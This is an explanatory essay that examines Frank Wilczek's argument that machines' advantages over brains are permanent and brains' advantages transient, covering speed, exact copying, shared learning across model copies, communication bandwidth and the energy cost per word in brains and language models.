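# Are the advantages of artificial over natural intelligence permanent, and how long will engineering take to match biology?

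## What is the claim, and what would count as matching biology?

Natural intelligence means the cognitive abilities of evolved organisms, here mostly humans. Artificial intelligence (AI) means the cognitive abilities of engineered systems, whatever their material, though nearly all of them now run on digital chips. Each has strengths that the other lacks. The physicist Frank Wilczek has argued that engineers will eventually give machines every strength that brains now have over them, but that brains will not acquire the strengths of machines.

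In "The Unity of Intelligence", an essay in John Brockman's collection *Possible Minds* (2019), Wilczek argued that the "advantages of artificial over natural intelligence appear permanent", while those of natural intelligence, "though substantial at present, appear transient". He offered this as informed opinion. The full chapter is public in a manuscript of the book under its earlier title, *Deep Thinking* (Epstein Exposed, 2025), scanned from a document that the US House Oversight Committee released.

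Two shorter pieces by Wilczek help in reading the chapter. *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is his answer to a question about machines that think, which Brockman's online salon Edge put to its contributors. *Ecology of Intelligence* (2019) is a talk from a meeting in Morris, Connecticut, which Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* presents as a sequel to the book. The talk covers much the same ground as the chapter, but with different figures and a different time estimate.

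### Neurons, transistors and neural networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse along its length. The pulse affects other neurons at synapses, the junctions between cells, usually by releasing a chemical there. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength and number of synapses. According to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, a human brain has about 100 trillion of them. The basic part of a chip is the transistor, a tiny switch that lets one electrical signal turn another on or off. A computation's substrate is the material and structure that carry it out, whether neurons or transistors.

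An artificial neural network is a program, modeled on the brain, that simulates neurons by multiplying and adding numbers on transistors. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each simulated neuron affects the next, so a parameter is loosely comparable to the strength of a synapse. Training sets the parameters from data. The network makes a prediction, then a procedure measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over a great many examples. Inference is the use of the network after training. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, read and write text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word.

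### What Wilczek credits to each side

In the chapter Wilczek names six advantages of machines and five of brains.

| Side | Advantage | Wilczek's account of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Speed | Electrons outpace diffusing chemicals: up to 10 billion steps a second, against a few tens of pulses a second in a neuron |
| Machine | Size | A neuron measures about 10 microns; artificial units are approaching molecular dimensions, some 10,000 times smaller |
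| Machine | Stability | Machines can refresh digital memory and keep it exact; the brain's continuous quantities can erode |
| Machine | Duty cycle | Brains tire, need food and sleep, age and die |
| Machine | Modularity | Machines have defined interfaces and accept new parts, such as an ultraviolet sensor; the immune system resists implants |
| Machine | Quantum readiness | A quantum processor could plug in as one more module; warm, wet tissue suits delicate quantum states badly |
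| Brain | Three-dimensionality | Brains use their whole volume; chip-making is essentially flat, and stacked boards communicate poorly between layers |
| Brain | Self-repair | Brains recover from many injuries or work around them; computers often need outside repair or a restart |
| Brain | Connectivity | A neuron has several hundred connections in a meaningful pattern; a computer unit has a handful in a fixed one |
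| Brain | Development | A brain grows by cell division, and experience then strengthens some connections and removes others |
| Brain | Integration | Eyes, hands and speech come already joined to the brain, after millions of years of selection |

These are round numbers, and some of them are loose. For speed, Wilczek compares the 10 billion steps a second with the roughly 40 frames a second at which people can still tell that a film is a series of stills. The ratio is 250 million, which he rounds up to nearly a billion in the chapter. In the talk he raises it to at least a billion, "plus an order of magnitude", which is about forty times what his own inputs give. His argument would work just as well with 250 million.

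Connectivity matters more, because Wilczek's argument relies so heavily on it. His chapter gives semiconductor technology a handful of connections per unit and the brain several hundred, while in his talk he allows perhaps a hundred and thousands. Another speaker at the conference, in Edge's *Communal Intelligence*, put the brain at roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, or 10,000 synapses per neuron; the Zuckerman Institute's total, spread over the same number of neurons, gives 1,000. So the chapter's "several hundred" looks low. But if machine units have a hundred connections, as the talk allows, the gap may be only a factor of ten or so, which is weak support for Wilczek's statement in the talk that the difference is so large as to be qualitative. His point about growth is stronger, because engineers in 2019 had no way to make sophisticated units that multiply and then wire themselves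 together.

The chapter and the talk also list different advantages. The talk includes machines' ability to download large amounts of information automatically, which the chapter does not list separately, though exact digital storage makes it possible. The chapter lists small size as an advantage of machines, while the talk lists compactness as an advantage of the brain. Both can be right, because a transistor is far smaller than a neuron, but a brain packs its neurons through a volume instead of across a surface.

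Quantum readiness is unusual on the list because machines have hardly begun to use it. The Quantum Insider's *Nobel Laureate* (2025) quotes Wilczek himself on Willow, a quantum chip that had beaten the best supercomputers at a specialised statistical problem. He called the result a fantastic victory, but then compared it to an archer drawing the bullseye around the arrow. Surya Ganguli (2026) still describes running neural algorithms on quantum hardware as a future possibility, a way to "go beyond evolution".

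Wilczek thinks some of the brain's five advantages are harder to copy than others. Three-dimensionality and self-repair "don't look overwhelming" to him, and he can see clear paths forward. For senses and movement, he thinks the components for superhuman performance already exist, and the difficulty is passing information between them and the processor quickly enough. He calls connectivity and development the most profound advantages, and treats them as a pair because development refines the sprawling wiring of an infant's brain. His estimate of how long engineers will need is mainly for these two.

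### The argument in steps

Wilczek sets out only one part of his case formally, the part about mind and matter. The rest is implicit in the two lists and in what he says about them. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Mind arises from matter, and physics already describes that matter well enough.
2. The machine's advantages follow from how engineers build machines: electronic signals, digital storage, defined interfaces.
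3. The brain's advantages are products of construction, and engineers can learn to construct things in the same ways.
4. Technical progress continues for long enough that they do learn.
5. So the machine's advantages last, and the brain's advantages do not.

Neurobiology and experimental physics both support premise 1. Neurobiologists have found no power of mind separate from physical events. Experimental physicists shield their instruments against passing cars, but have never had to correct for what people nearby are thinking. Wilczek concludes that natural intelligence is "a special case of artificial intelligence". An artefact that reproduced the physical processes in a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would show every ability an observer can detect in the brain.

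That conclusion rules out one kind of permanent advantage. If an artefact could do whatever a brain does, no ability can belong to brains alone for ever. But the conclusion gives no method, price or date for building such an artefact. Wilczek recognised this difficulty in 2015, when he wrote that natural and artificial intelligence differ "only" in how they are made and immediately added that "only" was "doing some heavy lifting". At the conference, Brockman asked him about replicating a brain, and Wilczek answered that this was a thought experiment and "not practical at all". The physicist Neil Gershenfeld objected that microscopes were close to reading out every synapse in a mouse brain. Wilczek replied that such a scan was very far from a functioning brain.

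Premise 3 therefore needs its own support. The brain provides some, because it shows that matter can be wired this densely and can assemble itself. Wilczek can point to incremental improvements on existing engineering for the advantages that are easier to match, but he has much less to offer on connectivity and development, chiefly the hope that biologists will come to understand growth well enough for engineers "to imitate its essence". This may well be right, but it is a prediction about both biology and engineering, and premise 1 could be true even if engineers found imitation too slow or too expensive to be worth doing.

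One objection to premise 2 is that if brains are ordinary matter, engineers can alter them too, so the brain's weaknesses could also be transient. Wilczek's answer is partly physical. A cell that signals by diffusion and chemical change cannot match a transistor's speed, and living tissue is poorly suited to quantum states. His answer also depends on where one draws the line between natural and artificial intelligence. He calls a brain with added electronic memory and senses a cyborg, and he does not credit its new abilities to natural intelligence.

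### Three meanings of "permanent"

On the most modest reading, a machine advantage is permanent if brains as they now are cannot gain it. Wilczek's reasons fit this reading best. No amount of practice will make a neuron switch billions of times a second, or free a person from sleep and death.

The advantage could also be permanent in the sense that brains could not gain it even if they were improved by drugs, genes or implants. Wilczek gives little argument for this, and some of what he writes suggests the opposite. He expects "cyborgs and superminds" to lead the coming evolution of intelligence, with people "empowered and augmented by smart devices". In 2015 he already described his laptop as an extension of himself that held part of his memory. Someone who works this way can use exact digital storage outside the brain, so whether the advantage still belongs to the machine alone depends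 partly on how we define it. Speed is harder to gain this way, because the brain still runs at its own pace.

"Permanent" could also mean that machines will never lose their advantage. That is a claim about history, so physics alone cannot settle it. Wilczek remarks in the talk that chips are delicate and that manufacturers must make them in expensive clean rooms. A society that lost those factories would lose the advantages of its computers once they wore out, but people would still grow brains without factories.

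### Three kinds of parity

"Catching up with biology" is ambiguous too, and the ambiguity does more damage, because people who disagree about dates are often dating different events.

Task parity means that a machine does a given kind of cognitive work as well as people do. Wilczek notes in the chapter, for example, that machines had become world champions at Go. Resource parity means that a machine reaches such performance with no more energy or data than people need. A Go program would have resource parity if it learned from no more games than a professional plays and studies in a career, and drew no more power during a match than the professional's brain. Substrate parity means that engineered hardware has the brain's physical properties: dense wiring, growth and self-repair. A brain starts as one cell and ends with some 170 billion, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A new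 theory of brain development*. A processor would have substrate parity if it grew from a single unit in this way, wired itself as it grew, and worked around later damage.

Matching biology in one respect does not mean matching it in others. The champion Go programs ran on ordinary flat chips that could not grow or heal. A newborn child has all of the brain's substrate but cannot play Go. A flat, rigid chip might some day match a brain's energy efficiency without resembling it in any other way.

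Nearly all the brain's advantages in Wilczek's list concern its substrate; only integration is as much about performance as about construction. He lists neither low energy use nor a need for little data. In the talk, he instead praises learning by interaction with the world, which he says may look slow and inefficient but is worth it because so much information comes in. He therefore barely addresses resource parity.

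### How long Wilczek expects it to take

In the chapter, Wilczek guesses that it will be "many decades before engineering catches up", but "few centuries". He assumes that technical progress stays vigorous, "barring catastrophic wars, climate change, or plagues". This condition applies to the upper limit of a few centuries, since the guess would set no upper limit if such a disaster halted progress.

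In the talk, a few months after the book came out, Wilczek's estimate was "decades, if not centuries", which is vaguer at both ends than the chapter's. He was also estimating the time to a "crossover" at which artificial intelligence outstrips human intelligence, whereas the chapter's estimate is for when engineering equals the brain's advantages. He thought the crossover was not imminent "because the engineering substrate just isn't there".

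Other predicted dates related to Wilczek's argument also depend on what is being predicted. In PBS's *How Physics Will Change—and Change the World—in 100 Years*, Wilczek included self-repairing, self-assembling and self-reproducing machines among the changes he expected, which would put large parts of substrate parity within a century. Another contributor to Brockman's book extrapolated the growth of raw computing power and estimated, on a manuscript page hosted by epstein-data, that computers would match brains in two to four decades. That estimate is based on counts of bits and operations, which a machine could match without achieving any of the three kinds of parity.

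In the talk, Wilczek argues that machines will not soon surpass people in general intelligence because their hardware lacks the brain's wiring and growth. This assumes that broad task parity must wait for substrate parity, and his dates depend on that assumption more than on any other. He had some grounds for it in 2019, when, as he observed, no machine came near the general-purpose intelligence that a household robot would need. But machines had already surpassed people at chess and Go, which he also cites, without brain-like hardware. If general intelligence does require such hardware, one date serves for both kinds of parity. If it does not, machines could match people at most cognitive work long before anyone grows a processor from a single unit, and "many decades" could still be a fair guess for the processor.

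## Which advantages do machines have because of how they are built?

Wilczek lists speed as the first advantage of machines. He compares 10 billion switchings a second with 40 film frames a second. These figures are rounded, but the bigger problem is that they measure different kinds of events. One switching is among the smallest events in a computer, whereas seeing the stills in a film is a complete act of perception, which requires many neurons to fire one after another before the viewer can report anything. A computer also needs an enormous number of switchings to recognise a picture. It would be fairer to compare the speed of computer parts with that of brain parts, or the speed at which computers and brains do the same task.

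### Switches and signals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the speeds of neurons and microprocessors as part of a list of ten machine advantages, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and Bostrom's microprocessor takes about 2 billion steps, a ratio of 10 million. Wilczek's figure of 10 billion steps would make it 50 million. Both ratios use peak rates, which is probably the better measure because neurons seldom fire at their peak and most transistors on a chip do not switch at every step. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average in the mammalian cortex at a few pulses a second, and using that average for neurons alone would take the ratio into the billions.

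Machines have a smaller advantage in how fast signals travel between their parts. Light travels at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest pulses along a nerve fibre, which travel at 120 metres a second.

Neurons are slow, so a brain can carry out only a few steps in sequence in a short time. Bostrom estimates that anything a person does in under a second can use at most about a hundred sequential operations. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once, which suits recognising a face but not a long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the last.

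*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a deliberately cautious estimate of how much faster a machine could think with such parts. It assumes that a machine needs 1,000 switchings, one after another, to do the work of a single neural pulse. At a billion switchings a second, the machine could do the work of a million pulses in the second a neuron takes to fire 100 times, so it would think 10,000 times faster.

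The calculation covers only what a pulse passes on. It leaves out how a neuron determines whether to fire, and scientists disagree about how much circuitry that would need. It also assumes that every neuron has its own circuits, whereas most present machines keep a network's parameters in memory and fetch them as needed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, that moving the data can take more time than anything else. The figure of 10,000 is therefore an estimate of what transistors permit, and nobody has measured it in a working machine.

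### Why a fast thinker has to be small

Signal speed also limits size. Bostrom considers a system in which a signal must be able to travel from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. A fast nerve pulse covers 60 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, so a brain that meets this condition can be no larger than a sphere 60 centimetres across, or about 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom puts the limit for an electronic system at 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, which is a sphere roughly 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet.

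A planet-sized machine of this kind would be no quicker than a brain at anything that involved all its parts. To get the benefit of its transistors it would have to shrink. Wilczek made this point in a newspaper column that Rough Type's *AI*, a blog post, describes. In the time a 10-gigahertz computer takes over one step, light travels just over an inch, or 3 centimetres. Parts much farther apart than that cannot work from each other's latest results. In general, the distance a signal can cover in one step is

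d = v / f

where v is the speed of the signal and f is the number of steps per second. A machine that runs ten times as fast, and whose parts must keep in touch at every step, can be only a tenth as wide and has a thousandth of the volume.

The brain does better than the machine on this measure, the distance a signal can travel in one step. When a neuron fires 200 times a second, a pulse in the fastest fibres can travel 60 centimetres between firings, several times the width of a human brain. Light is much faster than a nerve pulse, but it travels only 3 centimetres in one step of Wilczek's computer because each step is so short.

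Data centres are much wider than 3 centimetres, so their chips work separately for many steps and exchange results at intervals. Genewein and colleagues name the links between thousands of chips as another possible bottleneck. A very large machine is therefore more like an organisation of small, fast thinkers than one large, fast mind. Wilczek suggested that advanced civilisations might shrink to think quickly, which would explain why astronomers have not seen any.

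### Reading, writing and ten bits a second

The gap between people and machines is much smaller for whole tasks. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or two a second, and 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 a minute (New York Times, 2024). Chatbots commonly write tens of words a second. Machines have a larger advantage in reading, because a language model can take in many words at once but has to write its tokens one after another. Genewein and colleagues say that current models can take in several books in seconds. Zheng and Meister's figures imply that a person reads roughly six to nine words a second, so a book of 100,000 words takes three to five hours. If "several books in seconds" means three books of that length in ten seconds, the machine reads a few thousand times faster.

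So an advantage of tens of millions in the parts becomes thousands in reading and perhaps tens in writing. The main reason is that a large language model does billions of arithmetic steps for every token. More hardware helps only with work that can go on side by side. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites Amdahl's law, which states this exactly. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of

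1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95 percent of a job can run in parallel, a million processors make it only 20 times faster, because the remaining 5 percent still runs in sequence. Extra processors can also be used to solve a larger problem instead of solving the same one faster. Even a modest gain in speed is worth having, since, as Sotala points out, a mind that ran 10 percent faster than its rivals would gain more than a month every year.

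Zheng and Meister tried to express the speed of human behaviour as a single number, in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so a typist who produces two five-letter words a second works at about 10 bits a second. Finger speed does not seem to be the limit, because people take in information at similar rates. One champion inspected a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is equivalent to about 18 bits a second, and the record for ones and zeros to about 5.

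The figure of 10 bits a second for a whole person is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the same survey gives 39 for speech across 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Even 50 is tiny compared with the roughly 1.6 billion bits a second that the colour-detecting cells in one eye can transmit. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10, as many as the whole person. Zheng and Meister found no satisfactory explanation for this gap. The brain seems to handle deliberate thought one item at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. A shortage of neurons cannot be the reason, since a realistic simulation of a simple decision needed only 2,000 of them. Human slowness must therefore come partly from how the brain is organised, as well as from slow neurons.

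The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times that the figure omits the unconscious signals that keep a person upright and walking, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. For conscious tasks, he found the argument nearly airtight. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines the figure more clearly, as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person removes each second. This measure excludes the work behind the outcome, so a chess player who picks one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits whether the choice took a glance or an hour of analysis.

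The same rule should apply to machine output. A chatbot that writes 50 words a second produces about 250 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's count, which is 25 times the typist's rate. The billions of bits its cables carry are not included in that figure.

### Exact copies

A digital circuit stores a bit as one of two levels, for instance a high or a low voltage. Anything near the high level counts as a 1 and anything near the low level as a 0, so if the voltage drifts a little, the circuit can restore it fully to the proper level. The strength of a synapse varies continuously, so it has no such level to return to. To correct larger errors, machines store extra bits that record whether the number of ones in a block is odd or even. A single flipped bit causes a mismatch, and several overlapping checks can locate it so that the machine can flip it back.

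A trained network can be copied exactly, so a copy of a copy is as good as the original. The network consists of its parameters and a program that uses them, and anyone who has both can run it on any sufficiently powerful digital computer. They can stop it halfway through a task, save its state, and resume a year later on different hardware. If they change the network and the result is worse, they can restore the old version. The saved state includes whatever the program has in memory, so a new copy can begin with all the experience of the old one, whereas a child, as Bostrom observes, starts out remembering nothing its parents learned. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that exact copies are easy to make as long as there is hardware to run them on.

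Sotala, Bostrom and the DeepMind group each drew up a list of machine advantages. Arranged by the feature of construction that produces them, the entries largely agree:

| Feature of construction | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast electronic parts | Serial speed | Speed of elements; speed of internal signals | Input and output speed; processing speed |
| Room for more hardware | Parallel power; memory | Number of elements; storage; added sensors | Working memory and memorisation |
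| Exact digital storage | Copying; transfer of skills | Copying; memory sharing | Lossless copying; moving between computers; shared learning |
| Reliable, replaceable parts | | Reliability and lifespan | Moving to new hardware |
| Open design | Better algorithms; new modules; adjustable motives | Editing; new modules, senses and algorithms | |
| Copies with the same goals | Perfect co-operation; better communication | Goal coordination | |

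The DeepMind list is shorter because it includes only advantages that grow with computing power. Sotala also lists human handicaps, such as overconfidence and answering an easier question than the one asked. A machine could in principle be free of these, though a network trained on human writing may well pick some of them up.

Open design is the advantage that needs the most qualification. Engineers can read and change any parameter in a network, while no surgeon can set a synapse to a chosen strength. But training set those parameters, so engineers often do not know which ones to change. Sotala recognised in 2012 that many of the advantages on his list depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. When engineers do not understand a network, trial and error can help. They can make thousands of copies, alter each one differently, and keep those that do best in tests. But short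 tests will miss defects that take a long time to appear.

### Pooling what the copies learn

Copies can also learn from one another directly. Neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explains how in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Many copies of a network run on different hardware and process different data. Each computes the parameter changes needed to learn from its data, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes.

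Suppose there are K copies with the same parameters, w. Each copy computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for every parameter, how quickly the error on that copy's data would rise if the parameter increased slightly. The copies exchange their gradients, g₁ to g_K, and every copy takes the same small step against the average:

w_new = w − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

The number η sets the size of the step. If a parameter is 0.50 in three copies, and the changes computed from their data are −0.03, +0.01 and −0.04, the average change is −0.02 and the parameter becomes 0.48 in all three. When the copies see equal amounts of data, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of the error over all the data together. Each copy therefore takes the same step as if it had seen all the data itself. The copies also remain identical, so they can repeat the procedure with the next batch.

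Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they share what they have learned. By Zheng and Meister's arithmetic, a person who took in 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleep would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. A single exchange is about thirty times as large. Much of what the copies exchange is repetition or noise, so the gap in useful knowledge must be smaller than the gap in bits. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton calls this way of sharing millions of times more efficient than the human way and gives it as one reason why large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

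Brains that are wired differently cannot pool their learning like this, even in principle. No synapse in a pupil's brain corresponds to a given synapse in the teacher's, so a list of the changes in the teacher's synapses would be useless to the pupil. Differently built machines have the same difficulty. Bostrom notes that direct memory transfer needs a standard format, and Genewein and colleagues restrict the sharing of gradients to copies of the same kind. They add that a record of another agent's experience may not be enough to learn how to act. For instance, a film of someone driving does not show what would have happened if the driver had turned the wheel the other way.

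Developers use averaging mainly in training. Once a chatbot is in service, its copies normally keep the same parameters no matter how much users tell them, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the practical weaknesses of current models. Bostrom's billion copies, each knowing everything that any of them learned in the past hour, are still a projection.

### One training bill, many copies

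Sotala puts the average cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Two or even three decades may pass before the child can do productive work. Raising another child takes that money and time again.

Suppose training a network costs $1 billion. If its owner runs only one copy, that copy costs far more than any education. At somewhere between 4,000 and 4,600 copies, the training cost per copy equals the cost of raising a child. At a million copies, it falls to $1,000 per copy, while raising a million children would cost $216 billion to $252 billion. A new copy can also start work as soon as a computer has loaded it.

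The full cost of each copy is T/N + R, where T is the cost of training, N the number of copies and R the cost of running one. As N grows, T/N shrinks towards zero, but R does not. R falls as hardware and algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these improvements cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. People also share some of the work of passing on knowledge, since an author writes a textbook once for all its readers, but each reader still has to study it, while a copied network can skip that step.

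### Mortal computation

The digital hardware that makes exact copying possible uses more energy than analog hardware might. To multiply two numbers, a digital chip has to drive each of many transistors firmly to one of two levels. An analog device can represent a signal as a voltage and a parameter as the conductance of a component. The current through the component is then the product of the two, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. This can take much less energy, which is one reason to think that brain-like hardware might bring machines closer to resource parity.

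No two analog components are quite alike. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), a learning procedure can work around the irregularities of its own device, but the same parameters would then give different results on another device. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) calls such computation mortal because the learned knowledge dies with the hardware. A newer device can learn to imitate the older one's outputs, but Hinton compares this to education, which he calls "a slow and painful process". Knowledge in a digital network is immortal because the same parameters will run on another copy of the hardware. Hinton drew this contrast in a 2022 paper, which *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes.

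Hinton thinks this trade-off favours digital machines. In the abstract for the *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, he argues that digital machines can also use backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients by working backwards through the network from the error. Backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. It needs an accurate description of every step in the network, which is not available for an analog device with unknown irregularities.

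One machine could have some of the advantages of both digital and analog hardware, even though *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines every computation that is not immortal as mortal. Engineers could write one set of digital parameters into many analog chips, accept small errors, and let each chip adjust to its own components. If a chip failed, only its adjustments would be lost. Engineers can also keep a chip digital and do the arithmetic inside the memory, which saves the energy of moving data and still allows exact copies. They cannot get the full benefit of both, because the more a network relies on the irregularities of one device, the more it loses when it is moved to another.

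Stability is an advantage of digital machines in particular, though Wilczek credits it to artificial intelligence in general. A processor with substrate parity would grow its own wiring and change it with experience. No two such processors would have the same connections, so engineers could not copy one exactly, load its parameters into another, or average their gradients. Because machines are modular, engineers could connect such a processor to ordinary digital memory, but the knowledge in the grown part would still be lost when that hardware failed. Wilczek's claim therefore holds more securely for machines as a class than for any one machine that has also acquired the brain's advantages.

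### Shared faults and slow experiments

Copies that share knowledge also share mistakes. If three advisers are each wrong one time in ten, independently of one another, a majority vote among them is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If the advisers are instead copies that always give the same answer, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time, however many copies take part. Chatbots' answers vary at random to some extent, so a vote can remove chance errors, but it can't correct a misconception they all learned in training. Genewein and colleagues accept that more copies do not make the individual model more intelligent, though a large organisation of them may be much more capable. They observe that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel and less from real specialisation.

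Sotala thinks identical copies would make good colleagues because none would have interests of its own. But they would also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would be poor at checking one another's work. A developer can train several different networks to check each other, but must then pay for each training run and cannot average gradients between them. However, engineers can correct a fault in every identical copy at once, whereas teachers have to correct a common misconception pupil by pupil.

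The other objection, about speed, is that much of research consists of waiting for something to happen in the world, and a faster thinker still has to wait. Amdahl's law applies here as well. If a drug project takes ten years, with two spent on thinking and eight on trials, a researcher who thinks 10,000 times as fast will still need eight years, so the project goes only 1.25 times as fast.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development. The feats that Genewein and colleagues list fit this pattern. They include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, neither of which needed a laboratory. Even AI research involves some waiting,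 because the experiments are often training runs and better chips have to be manufactured.

Machines can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments by running many at once and by choosing them better, so that they need fewer. But neither method makes a patient respond to treatment sooner. Nothing in the physics of neurons will remove machines' speed advantage, but its value varies greatly between kinds of work.

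### Does narrow communication make people think more deeply?

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, has suggested that one of the machine's advantages may have a hidden drawback. In *Living Together* (2017), he defines the embodiment factor of an intelligence as its computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. For a desktop computer, he assumes about 10 billion operations and a billion bits a second, which gives a factor of 10. For a person, he assumes roughly 10¹⁸ operations and 100 bits a second, which gives 10¹⁶.

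The human factor, which Lawrence marks with a question mark, is very uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. Sotala cites estimates of the power needed to run a mind as low as 10¹¹ operations a second. That would lower the human factor to 10⁹, which is still a hundred million times the computer's.

The evidence for an advantage in communication is firmer. In an Oxford lecture, Lawrence (2023) put clear speech at about 2,000 bits a minute, or 33 a second, roughly three times Zheng and Meister's figure of ten. He also said that machines communicate about a million times faster, which is close to the ratio of the speed of light to the speed of sound. The gap is wider when measured in bits, as slides by Lawrence (2026) put machines at 600 billion bits a minute, 300 million times the rate of speech.

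Lawrence compares a person to a racing car with a huge engine and tyres as narrow as a bicycle's. People compute far more than they can express, so they have to choose what to say and guess how others will take it. They lack the bandwidth to consult a shared model of the world, so each person must keep a separate one that includes models of other people. He illustrates this with a scene a playwright described to him. A man comes home to find his partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, silent on the sofa. He goes to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realises that he knows. The sound of the kettle carries almost no information, but they understand each other because each has a detailed model of the other. A machine that could transmit its whole state would need such models less and might never develop them.

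This is a plausible account of why human thought relies so heavily on abstraction, though Lawrence presents it partly as speculation and offers no experiment that separates narrow communication from other causes. Genewein and colleagues take it seriously as a possible advantage of biological intelligence, but they also note that networks trained on human writing seem to understand human abstractions and reason with them. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture supports this observation, since finding it required a firm grasp of abstract mathematics. But mathematicians had supplied the concepts and posed the question. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether machines can form new concepts from raw data as people do.

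If Lawrence is right, engineers may still be able to remedy this, because they can narrow a machine's communication channel, even though people cannot widen the channel of speech. Developers could train machines to co-operate while exchanging only a few bits at a time and see whether they form richer models of one another. If they do, the brain's advantage here would be transient in Wilczek's sense, because engineers could copy it without growing neurons.

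## How much energy does thinking take in a brain and in a machine?

Wilczek's list omits the advantage people most often credit to the brain, its low energy use. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. One H100, an Nvidia chip that runs many language models, can draw 700 watts. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, the largest supercomputer draws more than a million times as much power as a brain, which makes brains by far the most efficient computers known.

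But watts measure only how quickly a device uses energy. A supercomputer that draws a million times as much power as a brain is less efficient only if it does less than a million times as much work. A comparison therefore needs a unit of work, and the result depends heavily on which unit is used.

### Joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, takes the word as the unit. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 a second, so each word costs

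20 joules a second ÷ 3.3 words a second = 6 joules

The brain uses 12 joules per word at 100 words a minute, and 4 joules at 300. For machines, Olin-Ammentorp used published measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's data-centre chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people do.

Newer measurements agree. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, used 0.151 joules per token when one chip served up to 512 conversations at once. At two tokens per word, that is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's figure. This counts only the chip's energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) cites Google's finding that host computers, idle capacity and other overheads bring the total to 1.7 times the energy of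 the active chips, which would raise the figure to 0.5 joules per word. Other models use far more. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a range of 0.36 to 7.2 joules per token, so the models at the top of the range use about 14 joules per word, more than twice as much as a speaker's brain.

The figure for the brain is at least as uncertain. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that any figure for information per joule depends on which energy flows one counts. Olin-Ammentorp counts all the brain's energy use toward speech, although a speaker's brain also sees, hears and regulates the body, reasoning that none of this is optional. But a brain uses only about 5 percent more energy on a demanding task than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). If speaking is typical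 of such tasks, it takes an extra 1 watt, or 0.3 joules per word, the same as for Qwen 3 32B. One could also argue for counting the whole body, since a brain needs one, and a body uses about 100 watts, or 30 joules per word. The estimate for one spoken word can therefore vary a hundredfold depending on what is counted. None of these figures includes the energy used in learning, where people have a much larger advantage.

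A model also needs more words for some tasks than for others. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules to write an average chat reply of 627 tokens, but 2,192 joules to reason through a problem in 7,035 tokens. A brain would use the larger amount in just under two minutes.

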